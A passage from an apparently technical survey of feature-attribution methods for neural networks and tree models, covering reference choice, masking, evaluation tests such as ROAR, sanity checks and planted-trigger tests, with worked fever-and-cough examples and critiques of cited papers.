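2. Go that fraction of the way from the reference to the input, compute the gradient there, and multiply each feature's gradient by $x_i - x_i'$.
3. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

Expected gradients takes one backward pass per draw, so 200 passes can cover 200 different references. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps for each of 100 references would take 5,000 passes.

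In the one-unit network, $80\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$, if the reference is a patient without symptoms and $\alpha = 0.3$, the ReLU is inactive and both symptoms get 0. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it is active and both get 80. If the reference patient has only a fever, fever gets 0 and cough gets 80 for any $\alpha$ above 0. When the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, fever gets 80 in three-eighths of the draws of the reference and $\alpha$, and 0 in the rest, so its average is 30.

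The two attributions add up to 60, the difference between the prediction of 80 and the average prediction of 20. This completeness holds only on average, since the attributions from a single draw can add up to 0, 80 or 160. With 100 draws, the estimate for each symptom has a standard error of about 4 points.

| Reference | Product network | One-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |
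| Average patient | 30 and 30 | 40 and 40 |
| Patient with only a fever | 0 and 80 | 0 and 80 |
| All four kinds of patient, averaged | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |

The two networks make the same predictions for all four kinds of patient, but their attributions differ when the average patient is the reference. Expected gradients gives 30 and 30 for both networks, the same as SHAP with replacement. Expected gradients doesn't always match SHAP, because it still uses Integrated Gradients for each reference, and Integrated Gradients can differ from the Shapley value.

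A black pixel now gets credit from every reference image in which that pixel is lighter. The user still has to decide which data to draw the reference inputs from, and that choice changes the question being answered. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want a comparison with all applicants or only with those who got a loan.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and random attributions on synthetic data with correlated features. They used 18 metrics, which keep or remove the features that an attribution ranks highest and measure the effect on the model. Expected gradients scored best on 17 of them, but its lead over Integrated Gradients was small. On one metric, for example, it scored 3.73, Integrated Gradients 3.67 and the plain gradient 0.10. The reported $p$-value of $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$ is the probability of at least 17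 heads in 18 fair coin tosses. This calculation treats the metrics as independent, but they are variations on one another applied to the same data, so the $p$-value overstates the evidence.

In the other experiments, Erion and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for attributions that conflict with what people already believe about a problem. Integrated Gradients would need many extra gradient calculations for every training step. Expected gradients needs only a single draw per input, because the sampling errors average out over many steps.

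- **Images.** The penalty discouraged neighbouring pixels from having very different attributions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the resulting network was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one on very noisy images. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. With a penalty weak enough to keep accuracy within one percentage point, the gain in robustness was modest.
- **Gene measurements.** The network predicted how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, and the penalty encouraged related genes to have similar attributions. This gave the best predictions of all the methods tested. With a randomly rearranged network of gene relationships, the benefit disappeared.
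- **Health records.** The task was to predict ten-year survival after training on only 100 patients, with a penalty that favoured relying on few features. Over 200 random samples of patients, the penalized networks were more accurate and used fewer features than those with standard penalties.

None of this directly tests whether the attributions are correct. But similar penalties on the plain gradient worked less well in all three cases, probably because they don't stop the network from using a feature whose effect has saturated.

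### Finding a reference by unlearning

Choi and colleagues take the opposite approach and construct a separate reference for each image and network. Their method, UNI, first makes the network partly forget the image and then looks for a nearby image that the original network treats in the same way:

1. Change the network's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on this image.
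2. Add a small change to the image, and adjust it in ten steps until the original network's predictions for the changed image resemble the altered network's predictions for the original image.
3. After each of these steps, rescale the change to a length of 0.25, so that the reference stays close to the image.
4. Use the result as the reference for Integrated Gradients.

UNI was tested on six networks that classify ImageNet photographs. As the input moves along the line from the reference to the original image, the network's confidence should rise steadily. The rank correlation between position on the line and confidence was 0.89 to 0.99 for UNI, compared with 0.28 to 0.88 for Integrated Gradients with a conventional reference.

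Another test inserted pixels in order of importance and averaged the network's confidence over the insertions. UNI scored 0.56 to 0.71, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 for conventional Integrated Gradients. When the test deleted pixels instead, UNI was best on four of the six networks. A third test correlated the attributions of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing those pixels. UNI was best or tied for best on five networks, but its highest correlation was only 0.18.

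UNI's attributions were also harder to manipulate. After an attack that altered the pixels slightly without changing the predicted class, the rank correlation between the old and new attributions was about 0.3, while for conventional Integrated Gradients it was at most 0.14. A correlation of 0.3 still means that the attributions changed a lot. (The printed results for one of the six networks in this test are identical to those for another, which looks like a copying error.)

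The main difficulty is what UNI's reference represents. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical colour image, moves each value by about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a sixth of one grey level. The reference would look exactly like the original photograph, including the boat.

In the fever example, the reference at distance 0.25 that lowers the score most has both symptoms at about 0.82. The one-unit network gives it a score of 52, so Integrated Gradients would divide only 28 of the patient's 80 points. This is close to measuring sensitivity, or which tiny changes would make the network less confident. The steady rise in confidence is also less impressive because the method chooses the reference by looking for a nearby image with lower confidence. Someone who wants to know how much the boat contributed needs a reference without the boat.

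### Blanking out parts of an image

A more direct way to measure the boat's contribution is to remove it and run the network again. But a convolutional network, the traditional kind for images, needs a value for every pixel, so analysts often paint the region black. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied how this affects the predictions.

Blacking out small squares of ImageNet photographs changed the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. It labelled one photo of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. Once a quarter of an image was black, the predicted class usually had little to do with the original one. Across many photos with half their area blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions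 changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first, so the black squares themselves caused much of the effect.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that filling pixels with their mean or any other fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information. The filled squares form a visible pattern, such as a grid of black squares that looks like a crossword.

This bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours. The regions it ranked highest agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would. Someone debugging the network could therefore get a different list of important regions by choosing grey instead of black.

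### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

Vision transformers can process an image with part of it left out, without filling the gap. They cut the image into patches, typically 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers that includes its position. For each patch, each attention step computes a weighted average of information from all patches, with weights that sum to 1. This calculation works for any number of patches. If four patches have equal weights of 1/4 and one is dropped, the other three get 1/3 each.

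In tests by Jain and colleagues, a small vision transformer kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image removed, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Because no fill colour was used, LIME's explanations no longer depended on the choice of one. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the squares randomly blacked out also reduced the bias. Similar retraining made little difference to the transformer, and Jain and colleagues conclude that a transformer doesn't need it.

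Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, were less optimistic. They compared a transformer's class probabilities for incomplete images with those for the full images. Without extra training, the two were close when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but diverged as more were removed. The probabilities can shift without changing the most likely class, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers.

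Computing Shapley values requires predictions for images with any subset of patches missing. The formula gives the same total weight to each possible number of known patches, so about three-quarters of the weight falls on images missing more than a quarter of their patches. A transformer that is reliable only for nearly complete images is therefore not good enough.

### Training with random masks

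Covert and colleagues fixed this by training a copy of the transformer on incomplete images. For each training image, they chose how many patches to show, picked that many at random, and trained the copy to reproduce the original network's prediction for the full image. The copy can't do this perfectly, because the same visible patches could belong to many images. Its best possible output is the average of the original network's predictions over those images, which is the value function for conditioning.

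Painting the missing patches black worked about as well as dropping them if the network had trained on such images. Training therefore seems to matter more than architecture, and the retrained ResNet-50's result also supports this.

Calculating Shapley values for 196 patches is still a problem. Kernel SHAP, which estimates them from a sample of subsets, needed more than 100,000 runs of the network for one image. Covert and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer, the explainer, to output all the Shapley values at once. It doesn't need correct Shapley values to learn from, because they are the solution to a weighted least-squares problem. The explainer minimizes the average of

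$$\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

over random sets $S$, drawn with probabilities proportional to $(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|-1)!$, while its outputs $\phi_i$ must add up to the full change in the prediction.

For example, in Model B, the tree with the 10-point bonus for cough, learning only about the fever raises the expected output by 20, learning only about the cough raises it by 25, and learning about both raises it by 65. The SHAP values are 30 for fever and 35 for cough, the closest values to 20 and 25 that add up to 65.

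The explainer was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 120,000 runs. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, deleting the patches it ranked highest reduced the probability of the correct class to an average of 0.69 over the whole deletion process. The average was 0.93 for Integrated Gradients, 0.81 for the plain gradient and 0.95 for random deletion. On X-rays of bones and joints, it was 0.31 for the explainer, 0.80 for Integrated Gradients, 0.54 for the plain gradient and 0.85 for random deletion.

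This comparison favours the explainer, because the test removed patches using the same mask-trained copy that had supplied $v$ during the explainer's training. In another version of the test, which retrained a classifier on images with the important patches deleted, several other methods did better at first. Covert and colleagues attribute this to information in the shape of the deleted region. For example, a dog-shaped hole can show that the image contained a dog. When they also removed the patches' positions, the explainer was again best for small numbers of deleted patches.

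### Leaving a column out of a table

Pretrained networks for tabular data, such as TabPFN, can make predictions with a feature left out, without further training. TabPFN takes labelled rows as context, so to see what it would predict without cough, one deletes the cough column from those rows and from the new rows, then runs it again.

Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, use this to calculate Shapley values by retraining, which they call exact retraining, and compare it with replacement. When there are about as many rows to explain as labelled rows, exact retraining takes less computation than replacement with two or more background rows per subset.

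Their experiments covered three classification tasks with six features each, few enough to compute the values exactly from all 64 subsets. For the same amount of computation, exact retraining almost always had a smaller error than replacement. However, they treat replacement as an approximation to retraining, so part of its "error" is the difference between two value functions. The version of TabPFN they used could handle only about 1,000 labelled rows, though newer versions can handle considerably more. Each subset still needs its own run, so a table with many features requires sampling the subsets.

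Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, extend the idea to any model, including boosted trees. They label each row with the explained model's prediction instead of the true outcome, and let TabPFN predict these labels from the columns in $S$. Its predictions estimate the conditional expectation of the model's output, because that expectation is the best prediction from those columns under squared error.

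The simulation used eight normally distributed features, which made it possible to calculate the true conditional values and measure the errors. Methods that assume a normal distribution did best, as expected, but did much worse when the data followed a different distribution. When neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9, TabPFN was more accurate than methods that generate artificial values for the absent features. Across the whole study, which also included five real datasets, TabPFN did best in most cases. For models with abrupt jumps in their output, tree-based estimators were slightly more accurate but took much longer.

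This is useful for boosted trees, because averaging over branches can estimate conditional expectations poorly. A neural network can now estimate what a tree model would predict without a feature, and its estimate doesn't depend on the order of the tree's splits.

### What remains of the premise about networks

As Tseng assumes, most trained networks still can't run without a feature, but TabPFN and networks trained with random masks can. A vision transformer that wasn't trained with gaps in its input falls in between, much like XGBoost with its branch for missing values. Both produce an output when part of the input is missing, but it may not be the prediction one would expect from the remaining features.

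A mask-trained network also provides the prior belief that Tseng wanted from a reference image. When every patch is hidden, its best prediction is the original network's average prediction, which is about 2% for meerkats if 2% of the photos show them. The Shapley values then start from 2%, and nobody has to design an image that contains no information.

Mask training leads to a value function based on conditioning. An analyst who wants to know whether the network responds to a particular input, such as sex in the census example, still needs replacement and therefore reference values. Mask training also requires suitable data, and the resulting attributions explain the predictions of a fine-tuned copy, which may differ from the original's. An analyst with only a fixed network and its gradients still has to choose a reference. Drawing many references from the data at least makes the starting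 point the network's average prediction for a known group.

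## Tests of whether attributions predict a model's behaviour

Researchers have no list of correct feature contributions for a trained network or a large tree ensemble, so they test attributions indirectly. They compare methods with each other, deliberately damage the network, remove features, or plant a feature whose effect they know. Each test suits some methods better than others, often because of how it defines a missing feature.

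### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all said raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

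Krishna and colleagues defined measures of how much two explanations agree. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that the explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both. If one method ranks income, age and debt in that order and another ranks age, income and debt, their feature agreement for $k = 3$ is 1 and their rank agreement is 1/3.

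One study compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. One network used seven features of criminal defendants to predict whether the risk-scoring tool COMPAS had rated them high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants. In a network that classified news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions, but the correlation was 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

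On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, and methods from different pairs disagreed. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with a model's complexity because complex models are harder to explain correctly. But some disagreement also appeared in logistic regression, where log odds are linear in the features. Measures of sensitivity and contribution can both be right for a linear model and still rank the features differently, as the example of the investor with two investments showed.

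However, differences in what the methods measure can't explain all of their disagreement. On the news articles, Integrated Gradients agreed more with the gradient methods than with Kernel SHAP, even though Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP both measure contributions.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. When the explanations conflicted, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it and gradient times input in 7.0% of the pairs that included that method. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date, a match with their own intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, none of which is evidence about what the network did.

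A follow-up, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), trains networks so that explanation methods agree more, and lets the user control how much. But this changes the network, and two methods that agree can both be misleading. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to unstated choices, such as the value function, the reference input or the path, and propose a checklist for reporting these choices.

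Krishna and colleagues also applied LIME and Kernel SHAP to boosted trees and random forests, but did not apply the gradient methods to them. Comparing a boosted model's SHAP values with a network's gradients therefore changes both the method and the model. In the fever example, the whole difference comes from the method, because the tree and the network have the same SHAP values. When trained models make different predictions, separating the two effects requires running the same method on both. Two studies from 2026, described below, avoid this problem by comparing methods on the same networks or the same trees, but neither covers both kinds of model.

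### Randomizing a network's weights

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so an explanation that is useful for debugging should change when the weights do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turns this idea into a test. In a linear model, the gradient changes automatically because it consists of the weights. For a deep network, the test works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for the trained network.
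2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue towards the input until the whole network is random, comparing each new map with the original.

Another version of the test randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. Researchers usually compare the pixels' scores before and after randomization using rank correlation.

According to Wang and colleagues, the test showed that the maps from guided backpropagation did not depend on the weights, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with a coarse map from a late layer. Such a map can look convincing whatever the network has learned, just as an edge detector outlines the objects in any photograph. A companion test compares the original network's maps with those of a second network trained on shuffled labels. An analyst could also apply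 this test to boosted trees by refitting them to shuffled labels.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods. Every method that leaves gradients unmodified during the backward pass responded to the random weights, and the paper includes DeepLIFT in this group. The rank correlation fell to nearly zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a vision transformer with built-in attributions and found that the attributions changed a great deal when the weights did.

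Passing the test is weak evidence that an attribution is correct. A method that swapped the scores for fever and cough would also pass, because the swapped scores would still change with the weights. The test can identify a method whose scores don't depend on the network, but it can't rank the methods whose scores do.

### Inserting and deleting features

The insertion and deletion tests from the previous section also apply to trees. They ask whether the features that an attribution ranks highest do in fact raise the prediction. Insertion adds features from the top of the ranking, and deletion removes them from the top, so the lowest-ranked features stay longest. In the form that Li and colleagues use for decision trees,

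$$\text{Ins} = \frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d} v(\text{top } k), \qquad \text{Del} = \frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d} v(\text{bottom } k).$$

A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

For a patient with both symptoms, the expected output of Model B, the tree with 10 extra points for a cough, is 45 when only the fever is known, 50 when only the cough is known, and 90 when both are. Ranking cough first, as SHAP does, gives an insertion score of $(50+90)/2 = 70$ and a deletion score of $(45+90)/2 = 67.5$. Ranking fever first, as the Saabas method does, swaps the two scores, so SHAP's order is better on both, with a higher insertion score and a lower deletion score.

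The tests use only the order of the features. SHAP values of 30 and 35 get the same score as values of 1 and 1,000, so a good score doesn't show that the sizes are right.

The best order can also differ between the two tests. Suppose a model adds 10 points to a patient's score for a fever, a rash or both, and 6 for a cough. The patient has all three symptoms, and any symptom withheld from the model is set to "no". The Shapley values are 5 for fever, 5 for rash and 6 for cough.

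| Order, from the top | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cough, fever, rash | 12.7 | 12 |
| Fever, cough, rash | 14 | 14 |

The Shapley order does better on deletion because the last two features duplicate each other and keep the score low for longer. Putting fever first does better on insertion because fever has the larger effect on its own.

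Li and colleagues show that, with more than three features, there are always two sets of features for which no rule based on an attribution linear in $v$ can reliably determine which set better separates a high prediction from a low one. With 20 features, $v$ has about a million values, and the Shapley formula compresses them into 20 numbers, so many different functions get the same scores. This worst-case result guarantees that attributions will mislead users about some models, but not that they will do so for typical ones.

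TreeGrad-Ranker gives up linearity and searches directly for a good set of features. The tests used single decision trees trained on nine datasets, with 200 inputs from each. The competitors included the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, eight variants of the Shapley value that weight set sizes differently, and a greedy search. TreeGrad-Ranker was clearly better on insertion. The results section describes it as "competitive" on deletion, a weaker claim than the abstract's statement that it performs significantly better on both. The variant of the Shapley value that did best on insertion was often not the one that did best on deletion.

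TreeGrad-Ranker maximizes an objective closely related to these two scores, so we should expect it to have some advantage. The trees stay fixed in this comparison, which is a strength. But the test and all the rankings define $v$ by branch averaging, so a good result shows that a ranking fits that definition of absence, including its dependence on the order of the splits.

Removal tests favour attributions that measure the effect of removing features over gradients, which measure the effect of a small change. In image tests that replace removed pixels with black squares, the result may also reflect the network's reaction to the unfamiliar squares.

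### Removing features and retraining

Retraining is one way to stop unfamiliar inputs from distorting the test. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the best-known version, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of each image's pixels with a fixed value.
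3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat the training five times for each method and each share of pixels, to average out chance.

A large drop in accuracy after pixels are removed and the model is retrained is supposed to mean that the attribution method found the important pixels. On artificial data with known informative features, accuracy after retraining did not fall until an informative feature was removed, by which point 75% of the features were gone.

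In ROAR tests on real images, many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random. Some methods with strong theory behind them also did badly in later tests on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when Deep SHAP, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports poor results for Integrated Gradients, and presents them as a sign that satisfying axioms is no substitute for testing on benchmarks.

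This test does not clearly show that the methods are wrong, because ROAR trains a new network, which can use information that the original ignored. If a table records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, deleting the Celsius column and retraining does not reduce accuracy, even if the original model used only that column. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has been removed.

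Neighbouring pixels are redundant in much the same way. If a method's top pixels are scattered across the object, the pixels left between them still show what it is, whereas removing the top pixels of a smooth map removes the object in one piece. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a later variant, ROAD, both favour blurry attributions. The CIFAR-10 experiment from 2021 is consistent with this, because smoothing one of the attribution maps improved its result. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists several attempts to repair the test, many of which address problems caused by filling the gaps with a fixed value.

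### Keeping the important pixels instead

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another source of distortion, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes pixels starting with the most positive attributions, so pixels with large negative attributions remain, and these can carry a lot of information about the object.

A pixel can get a negative attribution even when it supports the correct class. Suppose a piece of bright fabric adds 1 to a network's raw score for "kite" and 2 to its score for "parachute". If these are the only classes and their scores were equal before, the probability of "kite" falls from 50% to 27%, so the fabric can get a negative attribution for "kite" even though it raised that class's score. A network retrained on images with the other evidence removed can still use the fabric to distinguish kites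 from classes such as dogs.

Cai and colleagues test two remedies. One ranks pixels by the absolute value of their attributions. The other keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so a good method should now give *high* accuracy after retraining. Redundancy among pixels matters less here, because the kept pixels only have to be sufficient for classification.

They also reduce the computation by freezing everything except the last layer and adjusting that layer on 10% of the data for 10% of the usual number of passes. This is about 100 times as fast as training a new network from scratch, and it keeps the test closer to the network that the attributions are supposed to explain.

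Cai and colleagues compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three networks, one each for handwritten digits and the photo datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10. With 90% of the pixels removed, all three methods looked worse than random under ROAR. When the test kept the top pixels instead, Integrated Gradients came first on every network. They then applied the version that takes less compute to two networks trained on ImageNet, a convolutional one and a vision transformer called Swin-T. The scores below are the area between the accuracy curves for removing the least relevant pixels first and the most relevant first. A random ranking should score about 0.

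| Attribution method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Gradient times input | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Expected gradients | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Each column covers one network, so differences within a column come from the methods. Integrated Gradients is far better than SmoothGrad on ResNet-50 but far worse on Swin-T, so a benchmark on one network is a poor guide to the best method for another.

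There are two reasons to be cautious about the lead of methods that use a reference input. First, Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, and they treat results that match this ranking as evidence for their test. This makes it harder to use the test as independent evidence for Integrated Gradients. Second, the test replaces removed pixels with the same reference that Integrated Gradients uses, so the method has the same built-in advantage as other removal-based scores.

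Cai and colleagues offer two explanations for the collapse on Swin-T. The output may be flat along most of the line from the reference to the image, which would make Integrated Gradients behave like gradient times input. The similar scores of the two methods fit this explanation. The other is that effects cancel along the line, as for

$$f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-x_2)^2$$

with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Both features get 0, although changing either one alone would change the output. The paper suggests that adding noise solves this problem by averaging over several paths, but it doesn't in this example. The slope for $x_1$ is $2(x_1-x_2)$, which still averages to zero if the noise does. In fact, any complete attribution that treats the two features alike must give both of them 0, because the output is 0 at both ends. The benefit of noise on Swin-T probably has another cause.

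### Planted triggers

In a more direct test, researchers train a network to give a particular wrong label when an image contains a hidden trigger, such as a small patch. They know that the patch determines the prediction and where it is, so they can check whether an attribution highlights it.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on 16 attribution methods from the Captum software library. They compared each attribution map with a correct map that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and measured the average absolute difference per pixel. Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but all except occlusion, which covers parts of the image, did worse than a blank map almost every time.

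The other 15 did badly, but average error overstates how badly. Suppose the trigger covers 4% of the image. A blank map misses all of it and has an average error of 0.04. Another map gives every trigger pixel the correct value of 1 and every other pixel 0.05. Its average error is 0.048, slightly worse than the blank map's, although anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once. A map that marked only the trigger's most important corner could also be useful without matching the whole patch.

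However, to beat a blank map, an attribution map would only have to highlight one pixel of the trigger and nothing else. Spreading credit over irrelevant parts of the image is a fault when the user doesn't know where to look. Occlusion's success fits the pattern of removal tests, because covering the trigger removes exactly what the researchers added.

### Why complete attributions can mislead about behaviour

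The tests described so far measure whether attributions find influential features. Many users have more specific questions, such as whether an applicant's score would rise if their income did. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues mentioned earlier implies that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods may be no help with such questions.

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the score a network gives a patient at 39 °C. The reference patient is at 37 °C. Two networks that use only temperature could both give 20 points at 37 °C and 50 points at 39 °C, but between 38.5 and 39.5 °C the first network's score could rise by 10 points per degree while the second's falls at the same rate.

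Because of completeness, every such method gives temperature $50 - 20 = 30$ points in both networks, so the doctor can't use the attribution to tell the networks apart. Changing the score at 37 °C to 50 would make the attribution 0 in both, and changing it to 90 would make it −40, without affecting the behaviour near 39 °C. The plain gradient is +10 in one network and −10 in the other, so the doctor can use it to see whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the score.

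The general theorem uses the language of statistical tests. The user sees an attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that its output rises or falls as a feature increases. Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For any decision rule based on the attribution alone,

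$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss already achieves equality, with 0.5 for both. The theorem has these conditions:

- The method is complete. It is also linear, in the sense that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The reference data include values outside the small range around the input that the question is about.
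- The models under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The proof generalises the temperature example. One can change the model far from the input to give the attribution any desired value, whatever the model does near the input. Boosted trees can't produce a sloping line, but the same construction works with steps, so SHAP values for trees have the same problem.

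The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the output of a method such as Integrated Gradients, which satisfies both of the theorem's requirements. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

Since the theorem is about the worst case, it leaves open whether trained models are usually this awkward. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse the average case for models of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the sign of a complete attribution differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. For $n=2$ and references with a mean of 0 and an average square of 0.6, the exact figure is about 30%. (The printed statement needs some condition on the mean of the references. If they are all 0.8, the signs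 differ only about 2% of the time.)

Their experiments with real data used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For 20 inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then tested whether attributions for the same networks could show if a higher or a lower value of the feature would give a higher output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not all. On images, every method performed close to chance.

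These questions concern small changes, so they favour gradients just as removal tests favour removal-based scores. The results provide little evidence about how well SHAP explains why a score is above average. They are evidence against the common practice of reading a positive value as advice to increase the feature, or a value near zero as proof that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that used values near zero to conclude that rules for admitting patients didn't matter.

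*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes the theorem for relying on complex models and offering little guidance on what to do instead. It proves that attributions to single features also fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. In the fever-and-cough tree, for example, one can assign the score to the pair instead of dividing it between the symptoms. This helps with interactions, but a complete attribution to a group still compares two distant inputs, so it wouldn't answer the doctor's question.

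### Running the model on the changed input

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, one runs it with several higher and several lower incomes and compares the average outputs. In their experiments, this took 20 runs per feature. For tabular data, each SHAP explanation used 500 sampled subsets and 100 background rows, which can require up to 50,000 runs, and usually gave a worse answer.

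To find out whether the model depends on a feature at all, one tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ and checks whether the output ever changes. If the model ignores the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, the chance of detecting it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

where $L$ is the largest possible change in the output per unit of change in the feature. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a 92% chance.

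The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a success rate of over 90% takes about 20,000 runs. That may be acceptable for a small network, but the method can't test every combination of pixels in a photograph. It also requires a specific question, such as which pixels belong to the watermark, and people often use attributions because they don't yet know what to ask.

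### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize SHAP on logical grounds. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

In the fever-and-cough tree, a patient with a cough but no fever scores 0. The absence of fever guarantees this score, so fever is relevant and cough is irrelevant. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the SHAP values are −30 for fever and +10 for cough. Cough gets a positive value even though it can't affect this patient's score.

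A simplified version of an example from Huang and Marques-Silva shows a worse case. A small decision tree predicts how many activities a student will take up. It predicts one for every honours student. For other students, it predicts none if they come from a city and four if they don't. All four combinations of honours status and city origin are equally common, and the prediction to be explained is for an honours student from a city.

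| What the model knows | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 |
| Honours student | 1 |
| From a city | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

The model predicts 1 for every honours student, regardless of where the student lives. Learning that the student is an honours student lowers the average prediction by 0.5 if the city is not yet known and raises it by 0.5 if it is. SHAP averages these two changes, so honours status gets a value of 0. The city gets all the credit, with a value of −0.5, even though it has no effect on the prediction for an honours student.

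Huang and Marques-Silva also checked every function with a yes-or-no output and four yes-or-no features, except the two constant functions. More than 99% of the functions they checked showed at least one of the problems on their list for some input. None showed the complete reversal in the student example. They say the problems arise because SHAP averages over sets in which the decisive feature is unknown and because it treats class labels as quantities.

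To answer the objection about class labels, one can explain why the model predicted exactly one activity by using an output that is 1 for that prediction and 0 otherwise. Honours then gets a SHAP value of 0.5 and the city gets 0, as logic would suggest. But this doesn't resolve the example of the patient with a cough, because that tree already has only two outputs.

In that case, a defender of SHAP has to argue that the SHAP value doesn't measure whether the cough could change the outcome for this patient. It measures how the cough contributes to the difference between the prediction and the average, which includes the cough's effect when the fever is unknown: it raises the patient's expected score from 20 to 40. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't justify calling the result "importance" without explanation, since many users will take that to mean what Huang and Marques-Silva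 mean by relevance.

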